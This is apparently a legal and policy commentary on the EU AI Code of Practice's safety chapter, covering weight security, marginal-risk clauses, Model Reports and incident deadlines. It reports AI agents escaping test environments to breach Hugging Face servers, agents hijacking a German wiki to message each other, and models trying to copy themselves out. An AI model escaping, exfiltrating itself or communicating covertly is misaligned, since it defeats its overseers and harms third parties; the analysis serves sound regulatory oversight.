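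Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is also optimistic. A request in an obscure language or a home-made code may get past both the model's refusals and the filter for the same reason, so testers should attack all the safeguards together.

### Protection against theft

Many of the safeguards in the table don't work against someone who steals the model, so a company that accepts a risk because of its filters is also relying on its security, which Commitment 6 covers.

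The company starts by setting a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its protections must withstand. At a minimum, the goal has to include:

- **Non-state external threats.** These are attackers like the ten-person team with €1 million and several months mentioned earlier. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.
- **Insider threats.** These include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, accidental leaks, and AI models that try to copy themselves out.
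- **Other expected threat actors.** The Code doesn't name any, so the company has to decide whom else to expect.

To meet this goal, the company has to apply the measures in Appendix 4, which are much more specific than the examples for safety. They include:

- general precautions such as multi-factor authentication, email filters against phishing, rules for removable media and regular software updates;
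- a secure register of every device and location that holds the parameters, encryption of at least 256 bits with the keys on a dedicated security chip, and restricted access to data centres;
- authorisation for each person and program that can reach the parameters, with checks at least every six months, and limits on how fast data can leave;
- background checks on staff with access, sandboxes (isolated computing environments) around models, and checks for tampering with training data;
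- attacks by the company's own testers, bug bounties, tests of staff integrity, and a security team that monitors alerts and responds to breaches.

The limit on outgoing data works because large models are big files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy it in under six hours. At 1 megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing.

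A company can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in its Model Report. It can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. The protection has to last until the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them, even if the company no longer sells the model.

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal such a model. But the Code doesn't specify whether the model must be inferior in every respect. A model that is worse at mathematics and writing than the best downloadable one, but better at finding software flaws, would still be worth stealing. The exemption should therefore apply only if the downloadable model is at least as good at everything relevant to the systemic risks.

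### Is the minimum attacker strong enough?

Security against an attacker with €1 million is too weak a standard for the strongest models. A competitor or foreign government that stole such a model would save far more than that in training costs, so it could afford a much larger operation.

The Code mentions *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, as a source of guidance. RAND sorts attackers into five categories, and the Code's minimum closely matches the middle one. The next category, the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, involves about 100 people, a year of work, up to $10 million and state powers such as intercepting communications. In the top category, a state gives the theft high priority and may spend up to $1 billion over several years. RAND thought that no company could yet reliably defend itself against such an attack, and that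 doing so would require government help.

The drafters had fair reasons to leave protection against state attackers out of the minimum requirements. Defences against them are expensive and slow down research, and the chapter also applies to models that no intelligence service would try to steal.

However, a company can't automatically adopt the minimum, because its Security Goal must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities and any other attackers it expects. A developer whose Framework describes a model that can break into well-protected critical systems can't plausibly claim that no state would want it. The AI Office should compare the Framework's description of model capabilities with its Security Goal. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Office sent formal requests to leading AI companies for details of their security practices,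 according to Wright.

AI also makes the minimum harder to interpret. If a capable model lets one professional do the work of ten, the ten attackers in the definition can do what used to take 100 people. It seems better to assume that these attackers use the best AI tools they can get, including the company's own products. If a company instead read the definition as a fixed level of skill from 2025, the minimum would become easier to meet every year.

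### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors release dangerous models without comparable protections. These provisions are called marginal-risk clauses because the company argues that its own model adds only marginally to the existing risk.

OpenAI included such a clause in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. The company wrote in its announcement that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

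In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

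These policies are voluntary, and a signatory's Framework under the Code can be stricter. But copying a marginal-risk clause into a Framework would probably conflict with Measure 4.2, which has no exception for competition. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the basic requirement as deciding in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and keeping risks below them. Under a marginal-risk clause, another company's actions can change the acceptable level.

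The conflict is clearest with Anthropic's condition. If continued training would create an unacceptable risk, Measure 4.2 requires the company to make the risk acceptable before continuing, however close its competitors are. OpenAI's clause is easier to defend because the company would relax its safeguards only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase. OpenAI could argue that its model's risk remains acceptable and that only the estimate has changed.

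That argument depends on what counts as a risk "stemming from the model". The Code allows companies to take the rest of the market into account, for instance by studying the capabilities of other models. Its exemption from Commitment 6 for models weaker than a downloadable one also relies on marginal-risk reasoning, but it covers only theft, and the company still has to meet the other Commitments. Elsewhere, the Code lets a company compare its model with a reference model only if there are no reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable, which rules out comparison with a competitor's unsafe model.

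#### What the AI Office told signatories

The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories at the Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE, it said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin (2026), a German trade publication, dates the AI Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes the condition as strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

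The accounts differ on what the clauses would allow a company to do. One CADE summary refers to advancing a model's capabilities in response to competitors, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to changing the company's approach to safety. Digital Magazin describes the clauses as allowing the release of a riskier model. These are different decisions, since a company might have a good case for training a stronger model under its existing safeguards but none for releasing it with weaker ones.

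Digital Magazin adds that a company would have to document which competing model it used as its reference and which checks it would still carry out, and that the AI Office could reject the evidence. Neither CADE summary mentions these details, so they may be the publication's interpretation.

The AI Office evidently hasn't banned the clauses, but it also can't waive Measure 4.2 in a meeting. These facts are consistent if a company may use a clause to revise its estimate of a risk, with evidence, but must still find the risk acceptable under criteria it set in advance. A clause that lets the company proceed with a risk it considers unacceptable would still be a breach.

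#### The case for and against

Supporters of the clauses argue that one company's restraint achieves little if others don't do the same. Attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse, so strict safeguards on another model mainly inconvenience its legitimate users. The careful company may also lose customers, researchers and influence over industry standards to a careless one. In cybersecurity, holding back a strong model could increase the danger, because defenders would lack a tool that criminals already have. Supporters also argue that a company that publishes its conditions in advance is more honest than one that quietly weakens its policy under pressure.

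The main objection is that every company can make the same argument. Suppose that one unprotected model on the market creates a 2% annual chance of a catastrophic attack, and that each additional one adds 0.1 percentage points because most attackers who want such a model already have one. With five unprotected models, the chance is 2.4%, and each of the five companies, including the first, can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points. All five may find their own contribution acceptable even though none of them would accept the risk they have jointly created.

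OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't stop it. If the least careful company lowers its standards again, OpenAI can follow and still be slightly more protective. A firmer rule would be to estimate each model's risk as though no comparable model existed, much as OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. But that would remove most of the clauses' intended benefit.

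A company would also find it hard to prove that a competitor's model is unsafe. It can test how the model behaves, but it can't see the monitoring behind it or how many accounts the competitor has closed. The AI Office receives Model Reports from several developers and could make a better comparison, but it can't pass on their confidential contents. It would be sensible to require the company to ask the AI Office to confirm its claim before relying on it.

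Competition is a weaker excuse under the AI Act than under a purely voluntary policy. A competitor that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same duties under Article 55, even if it hasn't signed the Code, and the AI Office can act against it. The appropriate response to an unsafe competitor is therefore to report it, at least while someone can still shut its model down.

The clauses make most sense when a competitor has published a dangerous model's parameters, because no regulator can take back the copies. Even then, a company would have grounds to relax only the safeguards against things people can already do with the published model. If that model can help novices make known biological weapons but can't design new ones, companies still have no reason to weaken protections against new ones.

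## Filing and updating the Model Report

Once a company has decided to go ahead with a model, Commitment 7 requires it to explain the decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report (the "Model Report"). Each model normally gets its own report, but one report may cover several models if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. Smaller companies may go into less detail.

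### What the report has to disclose

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, capabilities and propensities, its training method and data, and how it differs from the company's other models. It lists the versions it sells or uses, because a version with weaker safeguards may carry different risks. It also explains how people use the model, including any part the model plays in building, supervising or testing other models. If a company relies on one model to watch another for sabotage, a flaw in the monitoring model could hide a danger in the model it watches.

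The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse to help, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything). The AI Office can use this specification to tell whether the company intended a particular behaviour. For example, a model that explains how to break into a network may be malfunctioning, or the company may have decided to allow such answers for security professionals.

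The core of the report is the justification for proceeding under Measure 7.2, in which the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how large its safety margins are. It must also describe how it made the decision, whether outsiders influenced it, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company that relies on a filter to block dangerous biology questions might write that its justification fails if someone finds a jailbreak that gets past the filter most of the time. If that happens, the company has to update the report. A vague condition such as "a major change in the threat landscape" would make it much easier to avoid an update, so the AI Office should insist on conditions that somebody can observe.

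Under Measure 7.3, the company reports how it searched for risks, the results of its risk modelling, its risk estimates, and its safeguards with their known limitations. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For example, if the company estimates the yearly chance of a serious biological incident at 5% without safeguards and 0.1% with them, the AI Office can see that the safeguards have to reduce the risk by a factor of 50, and that it should examine most closely how the company tested them.

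The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The company also explains how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with those of people and other versions of the model. For each relevant evaluation, it adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

Five samples can reveal a common fault but will often miss a less common one. If the testing software crashed in one run out of ten and the company counted those runs as failures by the model, five random runs would have only a 41% chance of including a crash. With 50 runs, the chance would be over 99%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should do so routinely for the tests on which a company's decision depends. The company must also hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even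 if it wasn't in the random sample. A run in which an agent escaped from its test environment would surely qualify.

Under Measure 7.4, the company includes any available reports from its independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers, and explains why it chose its evaluators or why it had none. The company doesn't have to endorse these reports, and the evaluators and reviewers keep control over publishing them. But the company must respect existing confidentiality obligations, so if its contract with an evaluator keeps the findings secret even from the AI Office, the Model Report may omit them. The AI Office could reasonably expect companies to write an exception for it into these contracts.

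The company also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how it expects later models to differ, and which new safeguards it plans. Under Measure 7.5, it reports material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture, a training method that is easier to spread over many sites, or a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. If a company discovered how to get the same capabilities from a tenth of the computing power, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one that now needs 10^25, but the Act would not presume that the new model carries systemic risk. Companies will be reluctant to disclose such discoveries, which are among their most valuable secrets, but the AI Office only needs enough information to understand the change, not enough to reproduce it.

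### Model Reports and system cards

Much of the Model Report overlaps with the system cards that AI companies already publish with new models. But the Model Report has a fixed list of contents, and leaving something out is a breach of Commitment 7. A company largely decides for itself what goes into a system card, so it can leave out a test that went badly, print only impressive examples, or describe its safeguards without their weaknesses.

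The two documents also have different readers. Anyone can read a system card, so a company has good reason to leave out dangerous details, such as a model's answers to questions about pathogens. The company can include these details in a Model Report because the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep it confidential. But outside researchers cannot point out mistakes in a document they never see. Martino Lena could criticise OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra because she had the system card. If OpenAI had explained this only in its Model Report, the objection would have had to come from the AI Office's staff.

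### When the report is due

The company in the running example releases its model on Monday 26 July 2027 and must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by then. It doesn't have to wait for an answer, because the Code gives the AI Office no power to approve models in advance. People may therefore be using the model before any official has read the report.

The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by Monday 16 August, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape, but not the test results. For three weeks, the AI Office would therefore have the company's conclusions without the evidence for them. If the company published the model's parameters in that time, nobody could recall the model,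 whatever the evidence showed.

The extra time applies only to delivering the report, and the company must still complete the full assessment before release. The Code doesn't explain how a company can find out whether the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, so the company would do well to ask before 26 July.

If the model is among the company's most capable ones on the market, the company must provide an updated report at least every six months. The first update is due by 26 January 2028. The update requires a new full assessment, though the company can reuse earlier work that is still valid. If the company needs external evaluators again and gives them 20 business days, they must start by 29 December 2027, ignoring public holidays.

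There are three exceptions to the six-monthly update:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The first exception does not apply if better testing methods show that an unchanged model is more dangerous than the company thought. The company still has to update its report, because its justification has become doubtful.

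### How a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

Companies release many models that are smaller, cheaper or slightly altered versions of earlier ones. It would be wasteful to examine each of them as if it were new, so Appendix 2 lets a company compare a new model with one it already knows. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, in these steps:

1. It chooses a safe reference model. This is either a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or one that has passed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, but for anyone else's the company needs all the information a full assessment would take, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.
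2. It checks that it doesn't foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model.
3. It runs light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks on the new model. All scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
4. It looks for other differences, such as weaker safeguards or new tools, that could materially increase the risk.
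5. It builds in a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

The company then justifies the result in the Model Report. For the risks in question, it does not need external evaluators before or after release, but it must still run its own evaluations and apply its acceptance criteria.

The test depends heavily on the benchmarks. If the reference model has already solved every task in a benchmark, no later model can score higher, and even a far more dangerous one would pass step 3. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench. The requirement that benchmarks be state of the art should rule out such benchmarks, provided the AI Office checks which ones a company used.

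#### A chain of small steps

Appendix 2 doesn't require outsiders to have tested the reference model. A model that qualified as similarly safe can therefore serve as the reference for the next model, because it has passed all of the assessment except the external part and the AI Office has its report.

Suppose external evaluators test a model that solves 40% of a company's hacking tasks. The company then releases a new version every six weeks and compares it only with the previous one. Each version scores two percentage points higher, which is fewer than two tasks on a suite of 88, so each increase looks like noise. After ten new versions, or 60 weeks, the model solves 60% of the tasks, and no outsider has tested it under the Code since the original. If the company's cyber tier begins at 50%, the company should have noticed from its own tests that the fifth new version reached it, but external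 evaluators are meant to catch what those tests miss.

The AI Office could use the Code to argue against this. The company may disregard an increase only if the risk doesn't materially grow, and the recitals require signatories to interpret every Measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and limit systemic risk. An increase from 40% to 60% is hardly minor. But a company could reply that Appendix 2 compares each model with its reference model, not with the first model in the chain.

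A better rule would compare every new model with the last one that external evaluators tested. With a limit of five points, the third new version in the example, at 46%, would need external testing again. Companies could write this rule into their Frameworks now.

A company may also learn that its reference model no longer qualifies as safe. It then has six months to find another reference model or make up for everything it skipped, and the newer model can keep its exemptions in the meantime. Six months is a long time if the reason was a serious attack, although Measure 4.2 still obliges the company to act at once if it finds the newer model's own risks unacceptable.

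### What the public gets to read

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies do not need to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

The Measure seems to require publication in some cases but not all. A company could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report, but that reading would make the Measure pointless. One could also argue that a summary is always necessary, since outside criticism almost always helps to assess a risk. Publication is clearly necessary where other people have to act on the information. For example, if a new model finds software flaws ten times faster than its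 predecessor, the people who maintain widely used software need to know so that they can fix the flaws sooner.

The condition is probably there because Article 55 contains no duty to publish, and the drafters could not add one. Each company therefore decides first whether the public needs to know anything, and the Code sets no date for the summary. A company that publishes a good system card can probably use it as the summary. One that publishes nothing would have to explain to the AI Office why nobody outside the company needed the information.

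Commitment 10 also requires companies to keep more detailed records, including descriptions of the model's architecture and of each evaluation, in case the AI Office requests them. They must keep these records for at least ten years after release, which for the example model means until 26 July 2037.

### Updates between the fixed dates

The company keeps monitoring the model after release, and what it learns can oblige it to update the Model Report long before the six months are over. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the risks. The examples are:

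- one of the conditions that the company named in its report has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have materially changed, for instance through further training or more computing time per answer;
- people use the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new research suggests that the company's tests were inaccurate.

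The deadline for updating the report depends on who caused the change. If the company wants to make a material change itself, such as letting its model operate a web browser from Monday 4 October 2027, it must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before then. If monitoring shows that criminals have connected the model to their own hacking tools, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report after learning of this. In either case, it must give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. The vague deadline for outside changes is a weakness, but a full assessment done in a few days would be of little use.

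### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Model Report is too slow for an emergency, so Commitment 9 requires separate reports on serious incidents. Companies must look for such incidents through their own monitoring and in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents.

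The time limit depends on the harm. The dates below are for a company that learns on Monday 4 October 2027 that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 6 October |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights (its parameters) | 5 days | 9 October |
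| Death of a person | 10 days | 14 October |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 19 October |

These are calendar days, unlike the business days for Model Reports, and the breach deadline falls on a Saturday. An incident can fall into more than one row. If criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network and a patient dies, the company has to report the breach by 9 October and shouldn't wait until the 14th.

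Providers have 10 days to report a death but only five to report a hack. The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, while the five-day limit has no counterpart there. The shorter limit for hacks also makes some practical sense, because a stolen model or an ongoing attack can do more damage every day, and it may take a while to establish that a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

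The company has to report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between its model and the harm, even without proof. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and its role, what the company has done, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company can add the root cause later. It sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, meaning it has taken steps to repair the harm where possible and to limit the risk. The final report is due within 60 days after that. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

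### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest test of these rules so far came in July 2026, before the Commission could enforce them. On 16 July, Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, when agents running on them left the test environment. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

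The five-day deadline fits best. This was a serious cybersecurity breach by any ordinary meaning of the words, and the Code explicitly includes cyberattacks. The two-day deadline would apply only if critical infrastructure had been irreversibly disrupted, which nobody has reported.

The start of the five days is harder to determine. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. But the intrusion started during an evaluation on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, so the earlier signs can't have started the five days for reporting it. At most they were near misses or smaller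 incidents, and they should have led OpenAI to look more closely at the risk.

The deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI was certainly aware by 21 July, so the deadline was 26 July at the latest. Arguably, the count started on 16 July, when OpenAI, which knew that its agents had been getting out, read that an unknown AI agent had attacked Hugging Face. The deadline would then have been 21 July. But the Code's wording on suspicion refers to whether the model caused the harm, and it is unclear whether suspecting that the model was involved at all is enough to start the count.

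Counting the deadline from when a company learns of an incident gives companies with poor monitoring more time, because they learn of incidents later. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, but the AI Office would have to enforce it separately.

### Did the duty cover a model under test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the model unreleased. He considers this a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that independent investigators examine aviation accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

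The argument is strong for the unreleased model, which OpenAI described as the main driver of the intrusion. It is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market and so was not being tested before release. The Code also covers incidents to which a model contributed only indirectly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the intrusion was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. An attack by unreleased models alone would lack the easiest legal basis for requiring a report.

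The Commission takes a broader view. One of its officials said that it won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This is sensible policy, since an escaped model can do the same harm whether or not it was for sale, but it is harder to find in the Act's text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and an escape isn't a supply. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption for testing doesn't cover real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI's agents were not supposed to be outside one.

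The Commission may also have another route. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55's duty to assess risks covers risks from a model's development, so this argument doesn't depend on the reporting rules, though a company could still invoke the exemption.

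As a signatory, OpenAI has also agreed to Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". According to the recitals, that includes development before release. A signatory that doesn't report an escaped test model therefore breaks this commitment, even if it doesn't break the law. It could still argue that the escape wasn't "serious", because Article 3(49) of the Act lists deaths, harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and infringed fundamental rights, but not cybersecurity breaches as such, and the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's.

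### Was a Model Report update due?

The unreleased model probably had no Model Report to update, because the first one is due only at release. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and the Code lists a serious incident involving a model or a similar one as an example of grounds for an update. OpenAI could reply that its justification for selling Sol still held because the version it sold had safeguards that the version under test lacked. This is difficult to argue because, under the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment normally refers to all versions that together make up the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. OpenAI's later tests of Sol without its production safeguards also provided new evidence about its propensities, because the model often attacked the surrounding infrastructure. An update was therefore due on the better reading of the Code. Since Model Reports are confidential,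 outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made one.

The intrusion also belonged in the first Model Report for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, because companies must consider serious incidents with similar models when identifying risks.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Herbosch. If it did so by 26 July 2026, it met the five-day deadline, at least on the more lenient reading of when that period began.

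OpenAI's record on reporting other incidents is mixed. In September 2026 it confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission received an incident report but refused to say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about the RubyGems security incident but had not filed a formal report, a Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

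Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office had sent both companies further questions the Friday before she spoke.

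The wiki case exposes a gap in the deadlines. Loss of control is one of the four specified systemic risks, yet every deadline in Measure 9.3 depends on harm, a breach or an infringement of rights. Agents used someone else's website for two months without permission, but they stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable damage. No deadline applies unless taking over the wiki counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. A company would have to treat such a case as a near miss, and the AI Office might first read about it in an updated Model Report several months later.

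## What changed between the first draft and the final Code

The takeover of the German wiki would have fit more easily under the March 2025 draft of the Code, which set a five-day reporting deadline for a serious cybersecurity "incident". The final text narrowed this to a "breach". Many of the rules described so far changed during the eight months of drafting, some more than once and not always in the same direction.

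The independent experts published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The first came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment on it in writing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The second followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, so the final version was almost ten weeks late.

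Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) explained most of their changes since the second draft in boxes after each Commitment in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They had received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final Safety and Security chapter has no such boxes, so the reasons for the changes between March and July often have to be inferred.

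### Fewer Commitments and no performance indicators

The first two drafts included key performance indicators, figures a company could use to show it had carried out a measure. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists them alongside measures and sub-measures. One indicator in the second draft was the number of hours engineers spent bringing out a model's capabilities. The third draft dropped all the indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version.

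The chairs had promised to remove the performance indicators, mainly because companies could game them. A company can log 500 hours of poor testing and meet a target that a better team would miss with 50. The chairs also wrote that some participants had read the indicators as compulsory, which they had not intended. The final text has no performance indicators. It does have a few fixed numbers that are harder to game, such as five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which the third draft's rules on Model Reports did not require.

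The third draft had 16 safety and security Commitments, and the final chapter has ten. Most of the content of the other six still appears elsewhere.

| Commitment in the third draft | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment along the entire model lifecycle | Measure 1.2, on carrying out the Framework |
| Adequacy assessments | The part on the Framework went into Measure 1.3, and the part on individual models disappeared |
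| Independent external assessors | Appendix 3.5 (before release) and Measure 3.5 (after release) |
| Non-retaliation against workers | An example in Measure 8.3, on risk culture |
| Notifications to the AI Office | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 |
| Public transparency | Commitment 10, together with documentation |

The most important requirement dropped from the final Code is probably the adequacy assessment for individual models. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model would meet the conditions for systemic risk, a company would have had to send the Office a description of the planned model. This would have covered its forecast capabilities, the planned safeguards and any serious risks during development, such as an AI model that made the company's researchers five times as productive. If there were such risks, the company would have had to send updates during training.

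Under the final Code, the AI Office gets the Framework early but receives no report on the model until release. This matters for cases like the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which an unreleased model played the main part. The final Code also drops the third draft's request that companies consider telling the AI Office when they put a powerful model they did not plan to sell into significant internal use. The chairs had written in March that they wanted to streamline the assessments further because companies had complained about paperwork, but they hadn't announced that they would remove the one on individual models.

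#### The recommendations to the AI Office

The third draft had an appendix with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. The final chapter's four appendices all set out rules or definitions for companies. Its recitals also omit the third draft's statements that the AI Office and the AI Board would regularly review the Code and that the Code could serve as a bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

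The AI Office can act without the appendix, because Article 56(8) of the Act already lets it encourage and facilitate updates. But under the preamble, signatories would have to sign any update themselves, which limits what a review can achieve. The drafters seem to have put more trust in interpretation. According to a new passage in the final recitals, AI develops so quickly that reading the rules in light of their purpose is "particularly important" to keep them effective. The experts also advised the Commission in the separate statement on frontier risks mentioned earlier.

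The definition of "state of the art" also changed. The March 2025 draft defined it as methods that industry consensus regarded as the most up to date, or that the AI Office had confirmed in guidance. It would also have let the AI Office list evaluation methods that were no longer good enough. The final definition, the forefront "that goes beyond best practice", sounds more demanding but doesn't provide for such a list.

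### Which risks every company has to assess

The first draft listed six compulsory risks: cyber offence, CBRN harm, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By March 2025 there were four, and automated AI research had become part of loss of control. It remains there in the final text as "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

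Large-scale illegal discrimination was still on the compulsory list in December 2024. The third draft moved it to a list of other risks, together with threats to privacy, the environment, democratic processes and the financial system. Companies had to assess one of these risks only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to their model's high-impact capabilities.

The chairs explained that they considered some of the risks they had left off the compulsory list serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The argument is reasonable for biased hiring tools, which the AI Act regulates directly, but it has weakened since the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, neither the Code nor the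 Act's rules on AI systems put much pressure on a company to look for discrimination in its model.

The final Code did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it set stricter requirements for identifying other risks. Every company now has to list possible risks, analyse each one and document the process. The final Code also added concentration of power, economic security and public mental health to the examples that companies must draw on. A company can still exclude every risk it lists after analysing them, as OpenAI's public framework suggests, but it can no longer skip the analysis on the grounds that it foresees no other risks.

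The definition of harmful manipulation changed more than its place on the list. The March version covered distorting people's behaviour so that their decisions caused significant harm on a large scale, and it expressly included large-scale fraud. The final version covers beliefs as well as behaviour and concentrates on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. An influence campaign that only changes what voters think is therefore easier to include. Large-scale fraud is no longer a named example, although it could still count as manipulation of a large population.

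The third draft also had a very strict rule of thumb for manipulation. It treated the risk as present unless the company could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that its model would enable an AI system to use the subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques banned by the Act. Hardly any company with a good chatbot could have ruled that out. Companies must assess manipulation even without this rule, but it would have made it difficult to argue that the risk was negligible.

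### From a common scale to each company's own tiers

The second draft required companies to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across all signatories. The chairs removed this requirement in March 2025 because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. The two did conflict, but the chairs could instead have limited that freedom. The lack of a common scale now makes it hard for the AI Office to pool companies' forecasts.

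The drafters also twice changed which risks need tiers. The second draft required tiers for every systemic risk. The third required them only for the four risks on the compulsory list, because participants had pointed out that tiers don't suit every risk. The final Code makes tiers the default but allows other criteria, as an exception, for risks outside those four.

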